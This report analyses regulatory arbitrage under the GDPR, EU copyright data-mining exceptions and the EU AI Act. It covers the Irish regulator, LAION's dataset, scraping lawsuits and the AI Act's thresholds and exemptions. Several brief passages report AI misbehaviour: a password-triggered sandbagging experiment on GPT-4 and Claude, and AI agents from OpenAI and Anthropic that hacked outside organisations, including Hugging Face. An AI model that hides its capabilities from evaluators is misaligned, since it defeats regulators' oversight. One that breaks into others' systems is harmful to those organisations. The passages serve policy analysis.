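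In 2025 France issued 84 fines worth €486 million while Ireland issued four worth nearly €531 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. TikTok accounted for €530 million of Ireland's total, and the remaining €773,000 came from Irish public bodies. Most of the French total came from two fines over advertising cookies, including €325 million for Google. Cookies come under a separate EU law that has no one-stop-shop, so France did not need to go through the Irish regulator. A company's choice of headquarters therefore determines its lead regulator under the GDPR, but not under every privacy law.

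Appeals explain the unpaid fines well, since the DPC can't collect until the courts are finished. They explain much less of the time the DPC takes to reach a decision, because there is usually nothing to appeal until then.

One of the DPC's most persistent critics is noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has brought many of the complaints against Meta. It objects to what the DPC investigates as well as how much it fines. After noyb complained about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the DPC examined some of the companies' uses of data but not their handling of especially sensitive information, such as data about health or political views. In December 2022 the Board ordered the DPC to open new investigations into this. The DPC took the Board to court, arguing that the Board could settle disputes about a draft decision but could not order an authority to investigate something else.

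The EU's General Court rejected that argument on 29 January 2025. It held that other authorities may object that an investigation was too narrow, and that the Board may then require a wider one. This matters for the choice of regulator because a regulator can easily be lenient by investigating narrowly, without proposing a low fine. The ruling does not establish that the DPC narrowed its inquiries to protect Meta. Two weeks before the ruling, noyb withdrew a separate lawsuit over issues it said the DPC had ignored, and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs, so no court ruled on that claim.

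The Board's interventions are the best available comparison because they show different regulators judging the same facts. In the WhatsApp and Meta cases, the majority wanted heavier penalties than Ireland did. But disputes reach the Board only when another authority objects, so these cases are not a representative sample of Irish decisions. They also don't show how many cases a different lead authority would have opened, or how quickly it would have finished them. Ireland looks somewhat lenient in the disputed cases and slow in many others, but this doesn't establish that companies located there to be regulated less.

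It is also hard to say how much the companies under the Irish regulator gained. They have received most of Europe's largest privacy fines but have so far paid almost none of them. Smaller firms that operate in one country are regulated by their national authority, and moving their management abroad to get a different regulator would rarely be worth the expense. The companies already in Dublin had paid to set up there for tax and staffing reasons before the GDPR existed.

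### What happened to websites' suppliers

The GDPR also helped some large technology companies in a way unrelated to the choice of regulator. Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and embedded videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracks the vendors that more than 27,000 top websites used before and after enforcement began on 25 May 2018. The researchers used software to load each site as an EU visitor would see it and record which outside companies the site contacted.

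In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The concentration index is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, so it can rise even when every vendor loses business. For example, if one vendor serves 60 sites and another 40, the index is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If the first loses 5 sites and the second loses 10, total use falls by 15%, but the index rises to about 0.54.

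Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded as sites added vendors again, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but such a sudden drop in the week of enforcement is hard to attribute to anything else.

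In slides for a 2020 talk, Johnson and colleagues give two reasons why privacy law might favour large vendors. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. A website also has legal duties regarding the vendors it lets collect its visitors' data, so a site worried about fines has reason to drop an obscure vendor before a well-known one.

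This is almost the opposite of arbitrage, because firms may have to answer for the partners they hire and so move work to partners that look safe. The shift would probably have happened under a single European regulator too, and stricter enforcement might have made it larger. Google could gain both from websites' fear of fines and from slow enforcement against itself, but the vendor study measures only the first. The study is evidence that compliance pressure can favour large firms, but it doesn't test whether Ireland is lenient.

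### Deadlines from 2027, and a new route to court

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border cases. It sets common procedures for the national authorities but does not change the GDPR's substantive rules. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.

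The lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) explains that authorities will use the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible. Complainants will also get to comment before the lead authority completes its draft, which should make it harder to narrow a case without anyone outside the authority noticing.

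The draft decision on WhatsApp took about 24 months, so it would have met the extended limit but not the ordinary one. The Google location inquiry would have missed both by years. In its 2025 budget request, the DPC warned that new EU laws, including the one on complaint procedures, would greatly increase its workload. It received less than a third of the extra money it requested. A deadline may produce faster decisions, but an authority short of investigators could also meet it by investigating less.

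The new procedure covers only cross-border cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes. It excludes domestic cases like the Tullamore hospital's. The existing backlog, including an inquiry the DPC opened in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train its Grok AI models, stays under the old procedure. The deadlines apply only up to the regulators' decisions, so they won't shorten the appeals that have kept most of the fines unpaid. Unlike the Digital Services Act for the biggest platforms and the AI Act for some models, the regulation doesn't move the largest cases to a central enforcer.

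On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice gave companies another way to contest a decision, ruling that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's 2021 decision directly in the EU courts. The General Court had dismissed the case in 2022, treating the Board's decision as a step towards the DPC's own decision, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland. The Court of Justice disagreed because the Board's decision had bound the DPC and left it no discretion over the result.

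A company that loses at the Board can now challenge both the Board's ruling in Luxembourg and the final decision in its national courts. This is a reasonable protection for a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, but it favours those that can afford both cases and gain from the delay. The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the law back to the General Court more than seven years after the DPC opened its inquiry.

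## Training data gathered by research groups and outside suppliers

After the GDPR took effect, websites dropped obscure vendors, possibly because they might be held responsible for them. AI companies, by contrast, sometimes have a reason to get training data from outside groups, including obscure ones. Collecting text or pictures from the web means copying millions of works, and EU copyright law gives universities and nonprofits more freedom to do this than it gives companies. A small scraping firm gets no such exemption, but it has less to lose in court than a large AI company.

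### Two exceptions for data mining

Copyright normally lets the owner of a photograph or an article decide who may copy it. Software that looks for patterns in a million photographs has to copy them first, even if no person ever looks at the copies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) therefore requires EU countries to allow copying for "text and data mining", which is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. It has two exceptions:

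| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long the user can keep copies | As long as the research needs them, stored securely | As long as the mining needs them |

Both exceptions apply only to works that the user can lawfully access, including those their owners have made freely available online. In *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, Szkalej (2025) argues that this condition can make even Article 3 hard for researchers to use.

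The European Commission's draft had only the research exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, the Dutch delegation proposed an optional exception for commercial mining, and the European Parliament then made it compulsory for every member state. The directive's preamble explains that researchers need not pay rights holders because only research bodies can use Article 3, so any harm should be minimal. That reasoning is much weaker if a company later uses what the researchers collected.

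The directive partly addresses this. A body does not count as a research organisation if a company has "decisive influence" over it and gets preferential access to its results. The preamble gives the example of a company that controls the body as a shareholder or member. Funding alone does not disqualify a body, and the directive encourages research bodies to work with companies and use their technology. A company that pays for a dataset anyone may download does not get preferential access, although it may be one of the few with enough computers to use it.

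### How LAION built its dataset

LAION is a nonprofit association in Hamburg. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption, and does not include the pictures themselves. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, another nonprofit, which archives the web. It then downloaded the pictures, used software to check whether each one matched its caption, discarded the poor matches and published the rest of the links and captions free of charge. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* found that nearly 155 million of the links, about one in forty, came from Pinterest and another 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops.

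Volunteers assembled the LAION dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, a newsletter article. Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI helped with computing. Stability AI also supplied the computing to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that came out of university research in Munich, and then built its business on that generator. Google used LAION data for its own image generator, Imagen.

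### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures in 2021. LAION had taken a watermarked preview from the website of his picture agency, whose terms of use banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the court to bar LAION from copying the photograph again.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case against LAION on 27 September 2024. It held that comparing a picture with its caption was data mining, and that building a dataset could be scientific research even though any discoveries would come later. It found that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies also used it. The court refused to judge the dataset by how image generators might later affect photographers' incomes, since nobody could have foreseen that in detail when LAION made it.

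Kneschke also argued that an AI company had too much influence over LAION. Two of LAION's members worked for the company, and in a 2021 chat a co-founder had allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court held that Kneschke had to prove decisive influence and that the two members' jobs did not prove it. He had not claimed that their employer got LAION-5B before anyone else. Outsiders rarely see how a nonprofit and its funders work together, so this burden of proof makes the limit hard to enforce.

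The appeal court agreed with the result on 10 December 2025 but differed on the opt-out, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). Article 4 requires an opt-out for online material to be machine-readable. The lower court had leaned towards accepting the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, because software might already have been able to understand it in 2021. The appeal court found that Kneschke had not shown that software could do so then, so LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as Article 3.

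This difference largely decides whether LAION's research status gave it any legal advantage. If the appeal court is right, a company could legally have downloaded the same photograph for the same purpose without a nonprofit's help, but if the lower court's view of the opt-out is right, only a research organisation could have done so. Many more websites now use opt-outs that software can easily read, so research status should matter more for a dataset made today than in 2021.

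Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's statement of the issues. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the German court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court's decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

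### Which duties "data laundering" removes

The American writer Andy Baio called arrangements like this "data laundering" in a 2022 essay. He argued that leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2022). One of his examples was a Meta video generator trained partly on more than 10 million Shutterstock clips that Oxford researchers had gathered.

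The label fits some legal duties better than others. Suppose a research body in Germany downloads 1 billion pictures, 100 million of them with valid opt-outs. It discards half for having bad captions and publishes links to the other 500 million, including 50 million with opt-outs. A company that uses the list saves a lot of work because it doesn't have to download and check the discarded half, which includes 50 million opted-out pictures it could not lawfully have downloaded. But the list contains only links, so the company has to download the remaining pictures itself to train on them. Article 3 doesn't cover those copies, and Article 4 doesn't cover the 50 million with opt-outs, so the company still needs permission for those.

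A company is less exposed to copyright claims if the research group also trains the model, because the company can then offer the finished model to customers without ever copying a picture for training. Whether the company is still liable depends partly on whether the model itself contains copies, and courts have disagreed about that. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) indicate that the court treated song lyrics memorised by a model as copies and held OpenAI responsible when simple prompts reproduced them. OpenAI's appeal is listed at the higher court. Also in November 2025, a London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it had learned from and so was not itself an infringing copy.

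Getty Images' London case against Stability AI shows that a rights holder can sue the commercial user of a dataset even when a nonprofit, in this case LAION, made it. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The location of the computers, rather than LAION's research status, protected Stability AI from that claim.

The Munich court also held that the mining exception covers copying to build a dataset but not copying to train the model. If other courts follow it, a research body's dataset could be lawful while a company's training on it was not. But Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took a different view in a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, in a case against Google. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar thinks Article 4 usually covers training, provided the developer does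 not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

Other laws apply to the commercial user. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, and no copyright exception allows anyone to download such images. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. Stability AI told Fortune (2023) that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, but people had already downloaded an earlier version.

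Intent is harder to judge than legal responsibility. Yew and colleagues note that research-only data sometimes reaches commercial products by accident, because large organisations struggle to track where their data came from. They also warn of wilful blindness, where a company does research under an exemption knowing that some of the data may leak into its products. They discuss this in connection with the AI Act's separate research exemption. Stability AI supported LAION publicly, so concealment is an unlikely motive, but the company may still have valued the legal protection.

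### Suppliers that scrape for customers

A company can also pay a commercial supplier to collect data. The supplier has no research exemption, so any saving must come from weaker enforcement, better technology or a greater willingness to take legal risks.

US courts have allowed some commercial scraping. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled for the scraping company Bright Data against Meta, because Meta's terms of use did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. More recent lawsuits have instead relied on a law against bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works.

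In October 2025, Reddit sued three suppliers, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, under that law, along with Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit alleges that the suppliers could not get past its defences and instead took its users' posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them. The complaint says Reddit set a trap by creating a post that only Google's search engine could find, and that the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. That would be good evidence that Perplexity got the post through Google, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Perplexity denies wrongdoing and says it summarises and cites Reddit posts without training models on them.

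In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi in California, alleging that the company disguised automated searches as human ones to get past a bot-blocking system, then sold the results. SerpApi replied that it provides the same information anyone can see in a browser. Both complaints give only one side's account, whereas the Bright Data decision was a judge's ruling.

The law that Reddit and Google rely on allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. A supplier responsible for a million violations would owe at least $200 million, which many suppliers could never pay, so this may be another case of the judgment-proof problem. Reddit's claims against Perplexity could therefore matter more than its claims against the suppliers. If customers are liable for data they knew a supplier had taken unlawfully, buying from a supplier with few assets no longer protects them.

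Some AI companies have allegedly done their own scraping. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleging that its bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims. Reddit sells access to its posts, and Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year for it. A company that gets the posts without a licence therefore saves a large sum, whether it scrapes them itself or hires a supplier.

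### Paying afterwards

Another case against Anthropic ended in a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful under US copyright law, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, even though it got them from others. Some came from Books3, a collection compiled by an independent developer, and most came from two pirate libraries.

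The settlement covered about 482,000 works from the two pirate libraries, at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not admit liability. It could keep selling its models. The court gave preliminary approval in September 2025.

The settlement cost Anthropic far more than buying the books would have. At $30 each to buy and scan, the works in the settlement would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Even seven million books would have cost $210 million. Piracy may have saved time, since Anthropic started downloading books in 2021 and only began buying and scanning them on a large scale in 2024, but it is unclear how much that head start was worth.

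Anthropic could afford the settlement because it had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. A start-up worth $100 million that had copied the same books could have faced the same bill and gone bankrupt. US law sets these damages per work, with a minimum of $750, or about $362 million for the works in the settlement. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the maximum fine for a large company rises with its turnover. Per-work damages are a much heavier burden for a small company, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford to pay after copying.

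Beforehand, the advantage is less clear, because the start-up would be largely judgment-proof, and authors and their lawyers have more reason to sue a company that can pay. In 2024 publishers won a $30 million judgment against the unknown operators of Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries Anthropic used, but had little prospect of collecting it. Anthropic's wealth let it survive the claim but also made it a more attractive target than the people who supplied the pirated books.

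### Open data and smaller developers

In the break-even calculation, a partner charges a margin and a large firm gains by buying in volume, but LAION's dataset was free for students and Google alike. *LAION Roars* reports that Christoph Schuhmann, the schoolteacher who helped found LAION, did not want large technology companies to be the only ones with so much training data. OpenAI had trained an influential image-recognition model on 400 million captioned pictures but had not released them, and LAION's data let academics build and study similar models.

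Open data also makes enforcement easier in one respect. Kneschke could find out that LAION had used his photograph, and Stanford's researchers could find the illegal links, because the dataset was public. Neither could have inspected a company's private collection in the same way. This weakens the comparison with money laundering, which depends on hiding where the money came from.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) disputes the claim that open-source AI breaks up the dominance of a few large companies. The costs of Stable Diffusion give Atkinson's view some support. Stability AI's founder put the market price of the computing used to train it at about $600,000, sixty times what LAION reportedly spent on the data. Free data is worth most to those who can pay for the computing, and that cost has risen sharply for the most advanced models. But Stability AI was a young company, and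 without LAION it would have had more trouble competing with companies that already owned huge image collections.

Photographers whose work went into the dataset have the clearest complaint, since Article 3 doesn't let them refuse or require that they be paid. Atkinson proposes limiting legal protection to genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. That would make it harder for companies to benefit from a research exemption. But start-ups would have to license pictures or collect their own, which large companies can more easily afford.

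## The EU AI Act's thresholds, exemptions and roles

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a research exemption that does not clearly exclude companies, whereas EU copyright law reserves its strongest research exception for universities, nonprofits and similar bodies. The Act also has a compute threshold, an exemption for open-source software and several roles with very different duties. A company can therefore change its obligations by changing how it describes its work, how much computing it uses or whose name goes on the product.

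### Who has which duties

The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build it into many systems. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video.

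| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI system in its work | For high-risk systems, follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system |
| Provider of an AI system | A company that develops or commissions a system and offers it under its own name | For high-risk systems, manage risks, keep technical records and check that the system meets the rules; for chatbots, tell users they are dealing with AI |
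| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that develops or commissions a model and puts it on the EU market | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models | The same model duties, plus testing the model, reducing the risk of large-scale harm, securing it and reporting serious incidents |

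High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and raise development costs by up to 17%. These estimates date from before most of the duties applied, so actual costs may differ.

### The 10^25 threshold and how to rebut it

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that much training takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. The presumption therefore affects only developers that can afford to spend millions of dollars on training.

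Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that, despite reaching the threshold, its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The developer has to make the case, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which reduces the benefit of stopping just short of 10^25.

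A rebuttal depends mainly on what the model can do, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission has broad leeway in making that comparison, and the standard will change as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the strongest in one year and well behind a few years later, when its developer should find the presumption easier to rebut.

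Developers may also try to make a model look weak. Yew and colleagues describe "benchmark shopping", where a developer reports only the tests on which its model does badly. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to perform differently on a test depending on whether the prompt contained a password. A developer that used a password to hide a model's abilities would risk a fine for misleading the Commission, so this tactic is closer to evasion than to avoision. Benchmark shopping is harder to punish because a developer can usually give some reason for its choice of tests.

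Another method is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. A developer might train the large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training material and train the small one. The Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate the material but does not mention the computing used to train the large model, so the small model is below the threshold, though it may have many of the large one's abilities. The Commission could still designate the small model, but it would first have to notice how capable the model was.

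### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If a company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for others. A company that exceeds the threshold has provider duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

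Under the test, if one of the largest models took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company can use just under 2 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider. But a company that trained a new model with that much compute would face the presumption of systemic risk.

The one-third figure is only a guide, however. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission decides case by case whether a change is significant. That discretion is useful because some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, can take very little compute.

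The original developer cannot use the one-third test to lighten its own duties. Orrick notes that any further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so hiring a contractor would not produce a "new" model with lighter duties. Under the US debit-card cap, by contrast, a bank's contract partners don't count toward its size.

### Three tiers of avoision

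Yew and colleagues sort possible responses to the Act by how much of it still applies afterwards. In the first tier, a company escapes the Act's scope entirely. For example, it might run a system outside the EU that scores European job applicants, then have an employee there read the scores and send only a hiring decision to Europe. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the company could argue that the output was a human decision. The preamble weakens this argument by stating that the Act should cover output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention. The argument would be weaker still if the employee almost always followed the scores.

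Google made a similar argument about location in a United States court. It argued that an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

The second tier consists of exemptions, which a company might use by presenting product development as research. In the third tier, the company stays within the Act but moves to a category with lighter obligations. A tool for grading exams is high-risk, for example, so its developer might present it as a general-purpose product useful in schools. But the Act judges a system's purpose partly by its sales materials, so the developer would find it hard to advertise the tool to schools without revealing that it is meant for grading.

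These are predictions, since Yew and colleagues published the taxonomy in June 2025, before most of the Act applied, and documented few actual cases. They also accept that courts may rule out some of the strategies.

### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption is meant to encourage research, innovation and economic growth by making AI freely available. It exempts open-source AI systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the transparency rules or involve a prohibited practice. Developers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

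Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but releases too little for others to benefit. It might publish a model that is too expensive for most people to run, or withhold the safety tools needed to use it lawfully in Europe. The Commission's guidelines close some of these loopholes. PPC Land reports that under them a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects users' personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security.

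The ban on charging favours companies with other sources of income. A company that sells advertising or cloud computing can give a model away and profit when people use its other products, while a start-up that depends on licence fees cannot. But the exemption mostly saves paperwork, so it is unlikely to be a large company's main reason for releasing a model.

### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption is meant to protect scientific freedom and support innovation. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, so that developers do not have to make every prototype comply.

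Neither provision requires a company to publish its results. Yew and colleagues think a large company could use the exemption to keep talented researchers away from competitors and build up patents, then start complying once it was ready to sell. That would undermine the Act's aim of fair competition, but a company could do much the same with ordinary research that the Act does not regulate. The exemption gives it little extra advantage unless the Act would otherwise have delayed the work.

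The word "sole" also limits the exemption, because a company that puts a research model into a commercial product has to comply from then on. The exemption most benefits companies that can profit from a model without selling it.

### Models that never leave the company

AI companies often use a model themselves before they release it, and may never release it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions can be riskier than public ones. Companies may remove safeguards so that a model complies with any request, or let it change code and start training runs.

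Kwon and Casper compare the EU's rules with laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress, as they stood in January 2026. They find three gaps:

- It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use at all.
- Assessments at fixed points can miss gradual changes.
- Regulators may not know that an internal model exists.

#### Whether the AI Act covers them

The argument that the Act covers internal use starts with its definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an AI system to its staff in Paris appears to meet that definition. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, which seems to leave out a model that only its developer can use. But under Recital 97, part of the preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own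 system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, argues that this covers most internal use at the leading developers, because they usually connect their models to tools and internal software.

The law firm Weil reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same recital. It advises that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act, unless it is "essential" to a product or service the company provides or unless its use affects people's rights.

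Much therefore depends on how "essential" is interpreted. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an internal model writes most of the software behind a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the model is hard to call inessential. The company could reply that its engineers could do the same work with a model it has already released. The second condition would matter more for a model that screens job applicants or analyses users' private messages.

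A company may have an even better defence if it lets only its staff in California use a model, because it has not obviously supplied the model for use in the Union. Regulators could point to the model's output, such as code that ends up in a European product, but that connection is less direct than an employee using the model in Paris.

Kwon and Casper do not think the research exemption covers a model that helps develop commercial ones, because the aim of that work is a product. They would apply it to models built for scientific study, such as one with deliberate flaws for safety researchers to examine. A company could have trouble applying this distinction to a model it uses for both purposes.

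The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may still cover such internal models and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

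The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties for advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. A company must therefore deal with risks during development if the Act covers the model, but the Commission's statement does not settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, called the AI Act "product legislation" and said there was no consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still in testing.

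#### Gradual changes and missing information

Even if the Act covers an internal model, its developer has considerable control over what regulators learn. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. If a model's score on a test rises by 2% each month, no single update looks material, but after a year the score is 27% higher.

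The Code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. They also receive reports of serious incidents, but these cover the failure itself and little of the months before it. However, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that although OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, developers may not have to report future ones.

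California and New York address internal use more directly. Both require the largest developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The summaries leave out the underlying test results, so regulators cannot independently check them.

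Unlike California, New York requires developers to register. Regulators can learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are using internally. California protects employees who report dangers, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to release outside the developer's custody. A company could use a model internally for years without triggering the ban, and officials might not know there was a model to request.

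Only a few companies could gain much by keeping a powerful model to themselves. They need the money to train it and enough valuable work for it to do, such as designing the next model. They also lose the sales from releasing it. This doesn't show that companies hold models back to avoid the Act, since they also want time for testing and may lack the chips to serve the public.

### Cheap routes and expensive ones

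Some other ways to reduce the Act's burden require almost no resources. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might avoid this by adapting a system with written instructions instead of further training, even if the effect is the same. A small firm can do this as easily as a large one. Weil advises US model developers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Such a clause is also easy to write, but the developer gives up its European customers, at least formally.

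Small firms may have the strongest reason to take these cheap routes. A compliance bill of €400,000 is 20% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €2 million, but 0.02% for one that earns €2 billion. Large firms also lose most of their usual advantage because the fixed cost *S* is close to zero.

Large firms can gain when their standard terms shift duties onto customers. Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose system under terms that prohibit using it to grade exams. If a small education firm uses it for that anyway, the change of purpose can make the education firm the provider of a high-risk system. The large company keeps the customer's fees, while the education firm has to pay for compliance or break the law. Yew and colleagues predict that providers will define their intended uses narrowly for this reason. A narrow definition can also be an honest warning that nobody has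 tested the system for other uses, so regulators would need to know whether the company was aware of what its customers were doing.

Distilling a model, or keeping the strongest one in-house, is far more expensive, but the systemic-risk duties these methods might avoid apply mainly to companies that have already spent millions on training. Wealthy developers are therefore the likely users of both methods, although a smaller developer might distil someone else's model.

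### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A developer of general-purpose models therefore cannot choose its regulator by moving its European headquarters, as it might under the GDPR's one-stop-shop. National authorities supervise most other systems.

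The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

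Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, access for outside testers and monitoring of use. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only brief summaries of their training data, or none. A company that ignores a request can face a fine after a second request.

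In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the probability *p* of a penalty under the Act for conduct during testing would be zero, and more inspectors would not raise it.

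The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches another company's computers counts as real-world testing. The developers could reply that they meant to run the test in a closed environment, and that an accident does not make it real-world testing.

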